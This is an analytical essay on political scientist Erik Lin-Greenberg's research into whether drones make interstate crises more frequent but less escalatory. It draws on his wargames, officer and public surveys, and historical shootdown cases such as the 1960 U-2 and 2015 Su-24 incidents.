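# Erik Lin-Greenberg on drones, autonomous systems and crisis escalation

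## The question Lin-Greenberg asks and the theory he proposes

Erik Lin-Greenberg is a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies how military technology changes confrontations between states. Most of his work concerns drones, which are aircraft and other vehicles with no crew on board. He asks whether a confrontation becomes more or less dangerous when a state sends a machine instead of people. He argues that drones lead states to use force more often but make each use less likely to grow into a wider conflict.

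Lin-Greenberg starts from two incidents near the Turkish–Syrian border in the autumn of 2015. In October, Turkish jets shot down a drone that had crossed into Turkish airspace. Russia, its presumed owner, denied losing any aircraft and did not visibly retaliate. On November 24, Turkish F-16s shot down a crewed Russian Su-24 bomber. Syrian rebels killed one of its pilots, and a Russian marine died in the rescue attempt, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia Security Update* (2015). This time Russia bombarded Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, struck a Turkish supply convoy and sent warships with long-range air defences to the Mediterranean, Lin-Greenberg (2019) recounts in his doctoral dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint*. President Putin ordered economic sanctions within the week, the broadcaster RFE/RL reported.

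The drone and the bomber differed in more than whether they carried a crew. Turkey's prime minister said the drone was Russian-made but that Moscow had told Ankara it belonged to someone else, according to Reuters' *Turkish PM Davutoglu says downed drone was Russian-made* (2015). Saxena and Jurecic (2015), in *Today's Headlines and Commentary*, quoted a BBC description of the wreck as apparently "a small non-military model plane". A government has little reason to retaliate for the loss of something that small, even if it cares nothing about crews. States don't usually go to war over a lost pilot either. Days after the bomber fell, Lin-Greenberg judged in *Now that Turkey Shot Down a Russian Bomber* (2015) that a direct Russian attack on Turkey was highly unlikely, because even Cold War shootdowns that killed airmen had typically drawn little more than harsh diplomatic notes. The difference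 to explain is therefore how strongly states respond.

Lin-Greenberg became interested in the subject as an Air Force intelligence officer. On active duty from 2009 to 2013, he led a team of 125 analysts at Beale Air Force Base in California and spent part of 2011 in Qatar and Afghanistan. Drones flew unopposed over Afghanistan at the time. Zimmerman reports in *A new world of warcraft* that Lin-Greenberg began to wonder how the United States would respond when a more advanced adversary shot one down. He earned his doctorate at Columbia University in 2019, joined the MIT faculty in 2020, and has co-directed the Wargaming Lab of MIT's Security Studies Program since 2023. His book *The Remote Revolution* (2025) grew out of his dissertation. In 2026 it won best-book awards from two sections of the American Political Science Association, according to MIT Political Science's *Prof. Erik Lin-Greenberg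 wins the Best Book in Foreign Policy*.

### Escalation, the ladder and crises

Lin-Greenberg defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. It is vertical when a state acts more intensely against its rival, such as by moving from surveillance flights to airstrikes, and horizontal when a state extends the conflict into new territory. The usual image of escalation is a ladder. The Cold War strategist Herman Kahn described one with 44 rungs, from political gestures near the bottom to interstate war and beyond. A crisis occurs when a change in how states interact makes fighting more likely. States in a crisis are already on the lower rungs of the ladder.

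The boundary between one rung of the escalation ladder and the next depends partly on the observer. Thomas Schelling, the economist and strategist, described thresholds that divide new activity from more of the same. A state under attack has to judge which threshold its rival crossed and whether the rival meant to cross it. Lin-Greenberg therefore treats escalation as a process of action and reaction, in which misreading matters as much as intent.

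He calls escalation controlled when a crisis stays local and short of sustained armed conflict. By that definition, a border with weekly shootdowns but no war counts as controlled, though someone who minds the shootdowns could fairly call it unstable. Much of his disagreement with pessimists about drones depends on this definition.

Kahn built his ladder before cyber operations existed and when drones were marginal. In *Evaluating Escalation*, published in the *Journal of Politics*, Lin-Greenberg (2023) objected that later research tends to compare a single new technology with "traditional" forces, which doesn't show how the new means rank against one another. He proposed ranking actions by the physical presence and visibility of the means a state uses. Disabling a radar by hacking or by bombing may have the same military effect, but the bomb puts something on the rival's territory that everyone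 can see. Lin-Greenberg surveyed foreign policy experts from several countries and built a ladder from their answers, with the more physically present and visible actions on the higher rungs. He concluded that the widely cited datasets of military disputes need more precise categories. The ladder records how experts rate actions in a survey, which may differ from how a cabinet reacts to them.

The book applies the same idea to drones, which "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", a phrase quoted in the MIT News article *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. A government that once had to choose between doing nothing and risking a pilot can now use a drone as an intermediate option.

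Nearly all of this research concerns remotely piloted machines. In his dissertation, Lin-Greenberg uses "drone" for a system that people operate from a distance, and he expressly excludes fully autonomous weapons, which can decide to use force without real-time human input. Neither kind of machine carries a crew that could be killed or captured, and his theory depends mostly on that fact. But the theory also assumes that a person is behind each move, and that the other side can try to read that person's intentions. He told MIT News that one of the field's unanswered questions is what happens as drones become more autonomous.

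### The view he argues against

A common worry about drones is that they make it too easy to use force. In *Drone Warfare* (2014), the philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps describe this as a moral hazard, because leaders whose own people are safe will launch risky operations they would otherwise avoid. Robert Jervis and Stephen Van Evera, working in the realist tradition, which explains state behaviour by power and insecurity, had similarly argued that war becomes more likely when technology makes attacking look easy.

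Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and James Fearon reached a similar conclusion by treating war as a calculation of costs and benefits. In the simplest version, a state launches an operation when pV − c is greater than zero, where V is the value of the objective, p the probability of achieving it and c the expected cost in money, reputation and lives. If the objective is worth 10, the chance of success is 60 percent and the cost with pilots at risk is 8, the result is −2 and the state does not launch. A drone with the same chance of success and a cost of 3 raises the result to +3, so the state launches. But if the drone succeeds only 20 percent of the time, the result falls to −1 and the state again does not launch.

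Lin-Greenberg accepts this reasoning about the first use of force but objects that it predicts little about what comes next. If the same reasoning applied to later decisions, leaders would keep escalating as long as force carried little risk. Yet crises differ widely in how far they escalate, partly because the rival also makes choices.

Before Lin-Greenberg, Michael Horowitz, Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann argued in 2016 that the effect of drones depends on the setting. Drones make strikes easier in counterterrorism and civil wars, but in a crisis between states they may be stabilizing because they reveal what a rival is doing. They also warned that vague policies on responding to a rival's drones could lead to misunderstanding and escalation. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Lin-Greenberg credited the three researchers with addressing drone losses directly but found their results mixed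 and the underlying mechanisms unexplored.

### The theory as a chain of decisions

Lin-Greenberg calls the theory "technology-enabled escalation control" in his dissertation and lays most of it out as a game with three moves. One state decides whether to send a mission, and with what. Its rival decides whether to shoot the aircraft down. If the rival does, the first state decides whether to retaliate heavily, mildly or not at all. Three of his four mechanisms each govern one move.

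**Increased initiation** means that, all else equal, states are more likely to launch military operations when drones can replace crewed aircraft or ground troops. This is partly because drones are cheaper. *Wargame of Drones* puts the cost of an MQ-1 Predator at just over $4 million, compared with $17 million for a crewed MC-12 reconnaissance plane of similar ability. Avoiding casualties matters more, because casualties can reduce public support for leaders. Autocrats don't have to fear voters in the same way, but they still answer to the coalition that keeps them in power. The "all else equal" condition matters because planners may still want a crewed bomber for its heavier payload, or hold back a new drone so that the adversary cannot study it.

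**Amplified aggression** is the prediction that a rival will act more aggressively against drones than against crewed aircraft because it expects a milder reaction. Leaders often assume that the other side thinks as they do, so a government that would react mildly to losing a drone expects its rival to do the same. Shooting one down removes a threat, signals displeasure and may yield wreckage to study or bargain with. Air defence crews often cannot tell whether the drone they are tracking is armed, so an armed drone may not seem more threatening than an unarmed one.

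**Restrained retaliation** concerns how the sender responds to a loss, and Lin-Greenberg later named this part of the theory "remote-controlled restraint". He argues that states retaliate less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft, for both instrumental and emotional reasons. States retaliate to deter further attacks, and, following Schelling, he holds that they do best to respond in proportion, so a small loss calls for a small response or none. Deaths and captures also provoke anger and a sense of injured national honour, and angry people accept risks for revenge. Losing a machine gives less cause for either kind of retaliation, and may fall below what the escalation scholar Richard Smoke called the "salience criterion", the level of harm at which retaliation seems warranted.

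The loss of a drone is also easier to keep quiet. The Pentagon took months to acknowledge that Syrian forces had shot down an American drone in 2015, which it could not have done if Syria had imprisoned an American airman. Lin-Greenberg's favourite example is the U-2 spy plane that the Soviet Union brought down in 1960. The Soviets captured its pilot, Gary Powers, and a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev collapsed. Lin-Greenberg told MIT News that the summit would very likely have continued if the plane had been a drone, which is plausible but speculative.

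**Tempered or tailored targeting** concerns information and is not part of the three-move game. States often fight because each misjudges the other's strength or intentions and has reasons to mislead the other about its own. Drones can watch a site for longer than most crewed aircraft, and a government can resume the flights after losing one. The intelligence they collect may temper a crisis by showing that the rival is not preparing to attack, or that it is too strong to attack without heavy losses. If leaders still decide to strike, the same intelligence can help them tailor the strike to a narrower target and cause less of the destruction that invites reprisal.

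In the 2025 book, Lin-Greenberg adds another argument to those about better intelligence and milder reactions to lost drones. He argues that attacks by drones are less likely to affront the target state's honour, and so less likely to provoke an aggressive response. The dissertation had only touched on this, suggesting that an aircraft without a crew may seem a lesser violation of sovereignty.

Amplified aggression and restrained retaliation have opposite effects on the risk of escalation, and the theory depends on which is stronger. In an invented example, a rival shoots down one crewed flight in 50 and the sender retaliates heavily half the time, so one mission in 100 ends in major escalation. If the rival shoots down one drone in five and the sender retaliates heavily one time in 40, the figure is one in 200. But if the sender retaliates heavily one time in ten, the figure rises to one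 in 50, worse than with crewed flights. Lin-Greenberg replies that states shoot at drones only because they expect a limited response. His reply holds as long as those expectations are correct.

One version of the retaliation claim also seems too strong. In describing the game in his dissertation, Lin-Greenberg assumes that a state that loses a crewed aircraft is more likely to retaliate heavily than mildly or not at all. That fits poorly with the Cold War record he described in 2015, in which states sent harsh notes and did little else. The hypothesis he set out to test is only comparative and doesn't need this assumption.

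### Where the theory applies, and where it may fail

Lin-Greenberg limits the theory to crises between states of roughly equal military strength, because each side can escalate step by step and do serious damage in the process. American drone strikes on militants in Pakistan or Yemen, the subject of much of the earlier literature, are therefore outside the theory's main scope.

The drone must also be used instead of a crewed aircraft, either on a mission that a crewed aircraft would otherwise have flown or on one that nobody would have attempted with a crew. The political scientist Jason Lyall argued in 2020 that drones make frozen conflicts easier to restart. As Lin-Greenberg summarises it, this rival argument is about cheap drones that support traditional forces and help a state threaten punishment, so both men could be right about different uses of drones. One difficulty for Lin-Greenberg's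 theory is that drones often fly alongside crewed aircraft, as he acknowledges, although he expects substitution to become more common.

In the dissertation, Lin-Greenberg lists ways restraint can break down even within these limits. A strike that kills many civilians or destroys a command centre may bring retaliation whether a drone or a crewed aircraft carried it out. Drone surveillance can reveal that a rival has crossed a red line, or supply the target locations for a first strike on its nuclear forces. A commander may mistake a reconnaissance flight for the start of an offensive. An attack on a drone's ground station or communications link, rather than on the aircraft, may look much larger than the attacker intended. Lin-Greenberg is less worried about repeated drone losses. He expects them to lead to tit-for-tat at worst, because nobody is killed or captured, though he concedes that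 they can eventually leave a state unable to conduct operations.

Another objection is that leaders may send drones on missions they care little about, in which case the low stakes would explain the calm that follows. Lin-Greenberg answers that China flies drones over disputed waters and that the United States has used them to watch Russian forces from the Baltics and Central Europe. He adds that a sender's wish to avoid escalation does not settle what the rival will do. These are fair points, but they do not remove the problem, because nobody can repeat the events of November 2015 with an uncrewed aircraft. He therefore turned to experiments, in which he could remove the crew and keep the rest of the crisis the same.

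## How states respond when a drone is shot down: the "Wargame of Drones" experiment

In the autumn of 2017, 28 people with military experience met at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and at Harvard University to plan the American response to a fictional shootdown. In the scenario, some teams had lost a drone and others a crewed aircraft. *Game of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019) gave a first account of the exercise, and the full study, *Wargame of Drones*, appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2022.

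### Two routes to restraint

Lin-Greenberg wanted to test whether states would show restraint and whether his two reasons for expecting it were right. The instrumental reason is that losing only a machine leaves a government with less need to deter the rival or destroy its weapons. The emotional reason is that such a loss causes less anger, and psychology experiments have linked anger to risk-taking.

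Lin-Greenberg drew three hypotheses from this. After losing a drone rather than a crewed aircraft, national security officials should:

- talk less about weakening the rival's forces or protecting their own country's reputation for resolve;
- talk less about punishment and revenge, and accept fewer risks;
- choose milder retaliation.

The last of these is remote-controlled restraint itself. It could be true even if he is wrong about the reasons.

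### How the games worked

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which people make the decisions. Militaries use wargames to rehearse plans and normally give every player the same scenario, which makes it hard to tell how much any one feature of the scenario mattered. In a comparative wargame, the researcher randomly assigns teams briefings that differ in a single respect, and the teams play at about the same time. The researcher then has each team's plan and a record of the argument behind it.

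Lin-Greenberg invented two Central Asian states for the wargame. Dakastan, an American ally that hosts a US airbase, is in dispute with its autocratic neighbour Katunia over a resource-rich border region. Forces backed by Katunia have been attacking Dakastan. Using fictional countries let serving officers talk freely without revealing classified plans. Lin-Greenberg gave players background on both countries' forces, politics and allies as a basis for their reasoning.

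A Katunian surface-to-air missile then hits an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams were told that they had lost an MQ-1 Predator drone, and the other three that they had lost an MC-12 Liberty and its crew of four. Each team of three to five people played a planning cell at a US air operations centre and had 30 minutes to write a response plan for a senior commander. Half the players had worked in air defence or drone operations. Note-takers recorded the discussions and asked every team the same questions afterwards.

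Lin-Greenberg argues that escalation between states can be studied even in a junior planning cell, because tactical decisions can have strategic effects. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without Moscow's authorization, which nearly led to US strikes on the island's air defences.

No one played Katunia, because a two-sided game needs a referee to rule on what each move achieves, and those rulings can bias the result. One-sided games are also easier to run. Lin-Greenberg treated each team, rather than each player, as one observation because governments make crisis decisions collectively. This left him with a sample of only seven, but teammates influence one another, so counting all 28 players as independent would exaggerate the evidence.

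### What the teams decided

None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike. All three teams that lost a crewed aircraft did.

The drone teams still responded. One moved later flights away from the border and wanted diplomats to condemn Katunia. Another proposed condemning it at the United Nations, threatened sanctions unless Katunia pulled its anti-aircraft systems back from the border, and assigned fighter escorts to future drones. A third combined a formal diplomatic protest with a higher alert level and another reconnaissance flight. The fourth planned a show of force near the border.

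Some of these measures could cause problems later. The team that wanted sanctions also threatened armed retaliation for any further attack, so losing a second drone would have forced it to strike or back down. The games ended before any team faced that choice.

The crewed-aircraft teams all planned to use force, though they tried to limit it. One considered hitting the missile launchers but worried that they would be hard to find and that a strike would kill Katunian personnel, so it chose aircraft hangars instead. Another argued at length over whether to strike at all. A cyber operations officer wanted to move forces into position first and attack only if Katunia did not change its behaviour, while an Army officer wanted to destroy a whole company of missile sites. The team settled on hitting a single site from Dakastan's airspace. The remaining team planned to strike only forces that got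 in the way of recovering the crew's bodies.

Recovery of the dead was itself a source of escalation. Two of the three teams sent troops into Katunia for the remains, even though they knew that doing so was risky and violated international law. The other asked for them through diplomats. Drone teams cared much less about wreckage. Two left it where it fell, one planned to ask for it back, and one would recover or destroy it only if that proved easy. (The dissertation has two teams asking for it back, a small discrepancy in how Lin-Greenberg summarised the plans.)

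### What the players talked about

The drone teams joked, with one Army officer asking, "Where do you bury the survivors?" Players who had lost a crew spoke with more feeling and described retrieving the bodies as an obligation. That contrast fits the emotional hypothesis, but the evidence for it is weak. Lin-Greenberg recorded a desire for punishment on only two of the three crewed-aircraft teams, and no player used words such as "vengeance" or "reprisal". He suggests that training in the law of armed conflict may discourage such talk. Every team spent most of its discussion on practical consequences.

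The results supported one prediction of the instrumental hypothesis but not another. All three crewed-aircraft teams wanted to weaken Katunia's military capability, and no drone team did. Lin-Greenberg had also expected drone teams to say little about reputation, but three of the four worried about looking weak, compared with two of the three crewed-aircraft teams. The drone teams feared that ignoring the loss would invite further attacks, perhaps on crewed aircraft.

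The groups also differed less in their fear of escalation than he predicted. All four drone teams raised it, as did two of the three teams that had lost a crew. Both groups saw the danger of a wider war and wanted to deter Katunia, but they disagreed about what the loss justified. One drone team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator."

### How much seven games can establish

Lin-Greenberg does not draw statistical inferences from the games, but a simple calculation gives some idea of how strong the evidence is. There are 35 ways to choose which three of the seven teams lose a crewed aircraft. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams would have recommended strikes anyway, only one of those 35 assignments would put all three in the crewed-aircraft group, so this split would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time.

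That figure depends on how one classifies the plans. According to the dissertation, the team that focused on recovering the bodies "held off on launching punitive strikes". If its conditional plan does not count as retaliation, two crewed-aircraft teams and no drone teams struck, a split that would occur by chance one time in seven. The dissertation also describes a drone team that first agreed to destroy the missile site, then backed down for fear of escalation. If that team had kept to its original plan, and the conditional plan counts as retaliation, all three crewed-aircraft teams and one drone team would have recommended strikes. By chance, all three crewed-aircraft teams would be among those four about one time in nine.

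The results are also complicated by the fact that these players worked through several scenarios. In one, they chose whether to send a drone or a crewed aircraft on a reconnaissance mission near the border. During that discussion, a member of a team whose drone was shot down in another scenario predicted that the United States would probably overlook the loss of a drone. If that discussion came first, the team had partly decided how to respond before it reached the shootdown scenario.

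In the games, experienced people considered a strike, weighed it against the value of a Predator and rejected it. This record of their reasoning is more persuasive than any measurement drawn from the games, which cannot show how often real planning cells would make the same decision.

### Separating the pilot from the aircraft

The games also changed two things at once. Teams that lost a crewed aircraft had lost a different kind of machine and four people, so their anger might have been entirely about the deaths. To separate the two, Lin-Greenberg gave 158 US military officers a similar scenario in a survey experiment. Some read that a rival had shot down a drone. Others read that it had shot down a crewed aircraft and that the pilot had died, been captured or been rescued. They then picked one of five responses, which he scored from 1 to 5:

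1. no action;
2. a formal diplomatic protest;
3. economic sanctions;
4. a show of military force;
5. a limited airstrike on the missile site that downed the aircraft.

On average, officers chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. Lin-Greenberg concludes that officers regard the two as fundamentally different, and aren't simply reacting to whether a pilot died.

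His dissertation reports two other surveys that used the same five responses, one of 78 mid-ranking officers and one of 1,609 members of the American public. Some of the 78 officers may also be among the 158, so adding the two military samples together could count some officers twice. In both dissertation surveys, the drone was a Global Hawk, the crewed aircraft was a U-2, and the attack took place in international airspace. The public survey also varied whether the rival was militarily weak or strong.

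| What the rival shot down | 78 officers: average response | 78 officers: share choosing an airstrike | Public: average, weak rival | Public: average, strong rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft, pilot killed | 4.24 | 57% | 3.50 | 3.48 |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot captured | 3.74 | 26% | 3.52 | 3.36 |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot rescued | 3.68 | 32% | 3.27 | 3.18 |
| Drone | 3.11 | 21% | 2.64 | 2.50 |

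(The dissertation prints 3.87 as the officers' average for a rescued pilot, but its own counts of their answers give 3.68.)

Among these officers, the gap between a drone and a crewed aircraft whose pilot died is about 1.1 points, and about half of it remains when the pilot is rescued. But with only 19 officers in each of those two groups, the remaining gap is about one and a half times its standard error, so it could plausibly be due to chance. In the public sample, which is much larger and gives a firmer estimate, about 70 percent of the gap remains when the pilot is rescued.

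The averages hide differences in which responses the officers chose. When the rival shot down a drone, 42 percent chose a protest or no response. When it shot down a crewed aircraft, between 14 and 21 percent did, whatever happened to the pilot. Support for an airstrike depended more on the pilot's fate. It reached 57 percent when the pilot died, but was only slightly higher when the pilot was rescued (six of 19 officers) than when a drone was lost (four). The presence of a crew seems to move people beyond a diplomatic protest, but most officers favoured an airstrike only after a death. Members of the public also largely rejected protests when the aircraft had a crew, although no more than 30 percent of any public group wanted an airstrike.

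Lin-Greenberg suggests that shooting down a crewed aircraft matters even if the pilot is rescued, because the rival has shown that it is willing to kill and the pilot survived only by luck. He also mentions that crewed aircraft usually cost more. Price seriously complicates the wargame results, because the Predator was cheap and ageing. One player joked that Katunia was helping to retire the old ones, and another said that losing an extremely sensitive aircraft might justify a raid or a strike. Price explains the survey results less well, because the Global Hawk is a large and expensive drone.

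Respondents may also infer details that a scenario doesn't state. McDonald and Walsh (2020) argued in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* that, for this reason, surveys about weapons that spare the user's own troops may overstate the weapons' effect on public support for force. In Lin-Greenberg's scenario, respondents who read that a pilot was aboard might assume that the mission was more important, and varying the pilot's fate doesn't remove that assumption.

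The officers' written explanations again give little support to the idea that drones make people care less about reputation. After a pilot's death, 65 percent mainly argued that the United States had to show resolve or protect its interests. The figure was 42 percent in each of the captured-pilot, rescued-pilot and drone groups. One lieutenant colonel in the drone group argued that the presence of a pilot should make no difference to policy. About a fifth of the officers in that group wanted an airstrike. The absence of strikes in the four drone games therefore does not mean that everyone favours restraint, since discussion within a team can hide a minority view.

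The response scale may have hidden part of the difference. More than half of the officers told of a death chose its harshest option, an airstrike on one missile site, and could not ask for anything more severe.

### Would others respond in the same way?

Lin-Greenberg concedes that players may take more risks in a wargame than in a real crisis because they know nobody will die. But he argues that professionals generally take games seriously because they might one day run a similar operation. Extra risk-taking should also affect every team, so it does not easily explain why only some recommended strikes. Four invented deaths probably provoke less anger than four real ones would. If so, the games understate how much it matters whether the aircraft has a crew.

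A bigger limitation is that the players came from the American military. Elected leaders usually make the final decision, and they may worry more about public opinion. Lin-Greenberg notes that officers draft the options leaders choose from, and that civilians in his public survey also generally preferred restraint. But we can't infer from either point how a cabinet in another country would behave.

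An earlier survey offers some evidence from outside the United States. In 2016, Horowitz, Scharre and FitzGerald ran an experiment for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and reported it in *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* (2017). Respondents imagined that a rival in a territorial dispute had shot down one of their country's aircraft, then said whether they approved of shooting down the next military aircraft the rival flew into the area. Among 259 Americans recruited online, 23 percent approved if the lost aircraft was a drone and 64 percent if it was crewed. A separate group of 656 respondents with more expertise, nearly half of whom had served in the military, gave very similar answers.

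Among 263 Indian respondents, the difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. They were much more willing than Americans to escalate over a drone. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that Indians may be more used to cross-border clashes because of their country's long dispute with Pakistan over Kashmir. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect, and people recruited online do not represent India. The result still matters because a contested border between two armed neighbours is closer to the crises Lin-Greenberg has in mind than a dispute far from the United States.

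The CNAS survey also found that respondents with military service were more likely than others to support escalation after the loss of a drone, but not after the loss of a crewed aircraft. If that is right, officers distinguish less between the two than civilians do, and Lin-Greenberg tested his theory on a group less likely to show the difference it predicts. In his own surveys, however, that difference was slightly larger among officers than among the public. He called for further games with civilian officials and with players from other countries, but nobody appears to have published any.

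The wargame's most important limitation for studying escalation is that it had no live opponent. Lin-Greenberg left one out to avoid biased refereeing, which was sensible for studying a single decision. But he defines escalation as a process of action and reaction, and his teams reacted only once. Katunia never responded to the airstrikes or fired again to test the drone teams' restraint. In a review of Lin-Greenberg's later book, Amer Alnajar of Kennesaw State University makes a similar complaint about its evidence as a whole, which Lin-Greenberg gathered one incident at a time.

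## Whether drones make conflict more frequent, and the overall effect: the evidence in "The Remote Revolution"

The wargames followed a crisis for a single move. In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg argues more broadly that drones produce "more but milder conflicts". The claim that conflicts are milder rests mostly on the restraint states show after losing a drone. Showing that conflicts are also more frequent requires evidence that leaders send drones where they would not send crews, and that rivals shoot at drones more readily than at crewed aircraft. Even if conflicts are both more frequent and milder, total escalation could rise or fall.

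### Sending drones where crews would not go

Lin-Greenberg tested the first point on the 78 officers who answered his dissertation's shootdown survey. They read that a rival state had begun developing chemical weapons and had earlier threatened to use them on its neighbours. The United States planned to destroy the production plant with special operations forces, crewed bombers or drones, depending on the version. In every version, there was a 50 percent chance that the rival would attack the force and a moderate chance that the mission would succeed. The officers then advised for or against launching the mission.

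Lin-Greenberg put the same choice to 303 members of the public. Another 1,609 people said how much they approved of the plan, which was described as having either a low or a high chance of success.

| Force | 78 officers: would launch | 303 public: would launch | 1,609 public: approve, low chance of success | 1,609 public: approve, high chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | 8% | 61% | 16% | 53% |
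| Crewed bomber | 31% | 52% | 20% | 61% |
| Drone | 63% | 57% | 40% | 77% |

Among the officers, two of 25 would have sent ground troops, while 17 of 27 would have sent drones. A third of the drone group gave the low risk to American forces as their reason. However, some officers who turned down the bomber suggested using a drone or a cruise missile instead. Because they objected only to the aircraft, the gap between 31 percent approval for the bomber and 63 percent for drones probably overstates how many operations drones would add.

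The 303 members of the public showed no significant preference. Lin-Greenberg suggests that they may have cared most about stopping chemical weapons, or may not have known enough to judge the risks. People in the larger sample did prefer drones, but the chance of success mattered more. More of them approved of a bomber raid that was likely to succeed than of a drone raid that was likely to fail.

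The wargame players preferred drones too. Six of the seven teams sent only a Predator on the reconnaissance flight near the border, and the seventh added a crewed MC-12 with similar sensors. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that this result does not directly test whether drones lead to more operations, because the flight would have gone ahead either way.

The larger survey gives the clearest sign of moral hazard, the willingness to accept riskier operations when a country's own people are safe. When the raid was likely to fail, replacing the bomber with a drone raised public approval from 20 to 40 percent.

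Schleusener, in *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*, accepts the book's findings and asks what could replace the restraint that risk to crews used to provide. He wants the US Congress to:

- let legal authority for semi-autonomous lethal force lapse unless Congress renews it every two years;
- make agencies certify publicly, before deploying new remote systems, how they will prevent civilian harm;
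- require a named person to authorise each lethal action;
- require prompt public reports when the government uses force against civilian vessels or non-state groups at sea.

These measures would make it harder to use lethal force casually. They would do less to limit unarmed reconnaissance flights, which start many of the crises Lin-Greenberg studies, and they would not bind an autocratic rival.

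### Shooting at drones

For the second point, the 78 officers read that an attack aircraft was approaching a coalition base in the Middle East. Aircraft from the same adversary had come near the base five times in the past week, but this one had come closer and was ignoring radio calls. Half read that it was a crewed Su-25 jet and half that it was a Shahed 129 drone. Each officer chose the strongest response they considered appropriate. The options ranged from doing nothing, through interception and warning shots, to shooting the aircraft down.

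Twenty of 39 officers would have shot down the drone, compared with four of 39 for the jet. Among the 303 members of the public, 36 percent would have shot down the drone and 9 percent the jet.

Lin-Greenberg's theory explains this by the shooter's expectation that a rival will not do much about a lost drone. Some answers fit the theory, such as one major's comment that destroying a drone sends a message without killing anyone. But the officers also saw the drone as more hostile than the jet, although both aircraft behaved the same way in the scenario. Fifty-nine percent of those facing the drone cited hostile intent or the need to defend the base, compared with 36 percent of those facing the jet. One officer suggested that the jet, an Su-25, might simply have a faulty radio.

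In a wargame with a similar intruder, a fighter pilot pointed out that warning shots have little effect on a drone because nobody is on board to see them. His team therefore planned to go straight from interception to shooting it down.

Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that practical differences of this kind, rather than the risk of escalation, drove some of the decisions. His theory links shooting at drones to the expectation of a mild response, but states that shoot because they think a drone is more hostile, or because they cannot warn it off, may do so even when the response will be severe.

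### Better intelligence and injured honour

The evidence that drones permit narrower action comes mainly from Israel. Its armed forces call the periods between major wars a "campaign between wars", in which limited operations weaken enemies and postpone the next large conflict. Yaakov Amidror, Israel's national security adviser from 2011 to 2013, told Lin-Greenberg that drones let states "do many little things instead of going to war".

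In January 2009, Israeli drones reportedly tracked a convoy carrying Iranian rockets through the Sudanese desert on its way to Gaza. Armed drones then destroyed 23 trucks and killed 43 smugglers. If the rockets had reached Gaza, Israel would have had to look for them in crowded neighbourhoods, at greater risk to civilians.

Good intelligence can also lead a government to do more than it planned. In February 1992 Israel sent a drone to follow Abbas al-Moussawi, the leader of the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah, and collect information for abducting him later. The drone tracked his motorcade so well that the Israeli chief of staff, Ehud Barak, got permission to kill him that day. Helicopters fired on the motorcade, killing Moussawi, his wife, his son and four others. Hezbollah shelled Israel, bombed a synagogue in Turkey and attacked the Israeli embassy in Buenos Aires.

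Lin-Greenberg cites analysts who think such reprisals are smaller than the attacks these groups would have carried out if Israel had left them alone, but nobody can check that. Both operations also targeted armed groups, whereas his theory is about states of roughly equal strength.

The argument that drone attacks injure the target's honour less has weaker evidence. The experiments in Lin-Greenberg's dissertation varied the aircraft that the United States sent, lost or faced, but none included a drone or crewed aircraft striking American forces. In 2019 he still left a version of this question, whether the weapon used in an assassination affects the reprisal, for future research. The intruder survey also gives some reason to doubt the argument, since people who see a drone as more hostile may find its attack at least as insulting.

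### What happened in real crises

History shows how leaders behaved when the stakes were real, but the presence of a crew was never the only difference between two incidents.

China began shooting down American reconnaissance drones in 1964 and claimed to have shot down five by the end of April 1965. It displayed the wreckage in Beijing, where more than 30,000 people reportedly came to see it. American officials had agreed in advance to answer "no comment". The United States did not retaliate militarily, but Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that it did not do so for crewed aircraft lost inside Chinese airspace either.

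Pilots from Taiwan also flew American-supplied U-2s over China, which shot down four of them between 1962 and 1965. National security adviser McGeorge Bundy told President Johnson that using Taiwanese pilots had kept these losses from having the political impact of the 1960 U-2 incident. Although the aircraft were crewed, Washington avoided a crisis because the pilots were not American and another government took responsibility.

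The Chinese exhibition also weakens Lin-Greenberg's counterfactual about 1960. He told MIT News that the Soviet Union would have been too embarrassed to admit that a drone had violated its airspace, but China put drone wreckage on display. Khrushchev could have done the same, although Eisenhower could have stayed silent more easily if no pilot had been captured.

Better evidence comes from May 1964, when senior officials discussed replacing U-2s with drones over Cuba. CIA director John McCone said that losing a drone would not create an incident quite like the loss of a U-2. Bundy expected the Cubans to "act much more promptly against a drone". Lin-Greenberg's theory predicts both reactions, and they came from people who would have made the decisions. But Defense Secretary Robert McNamara warned that if Cuba shot down "drone after drone", the United States would have to respond. The officials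 kept the U-2s for the time being, partly because the drones photographed less ground.

A memo from October 1969 comes closer to isolating the effect of having a crew aboard. Henry Kissinger told President Nixon that the crewed SR-71 spy plane and a new drone, TAGBOARD, both faced virtually no risk of being shot down over China. He rated an older drone about as likely to survive as the crewed U-2. Ticks on the memo, probably Nixon's, mark both drones and neither crewed aircraft. The White House apparently preferred drones even when the odds of a loss were similar. Nixon authorised four TAGBOARD missions, none of which delivered any intelligence.

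Earlier that year, North Korean fighters had shot down a US Navy EC-121 reconnaissance plane over the Sea of Japan, killing all 31 people on board. Nixon's staff drafted a speech announcing airstrikes, but Nixon instead resumed the reconnaissance flights and sent a fleet with four aircraft carriers, which left after a week of manoeuvres. Several advisers feared a second Asian war while the United States was still fighting in Vietnam.

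Lin-Greenberg argues, probably correctly, that even this response went far beyond what the loss of a drone would have prompted. But Nixon also had more reason to respond because the EC-121 was in international airspace, unlike the drones over China, and North Korea had seized an American spy ship, the *Pueblo*, a year earlier.

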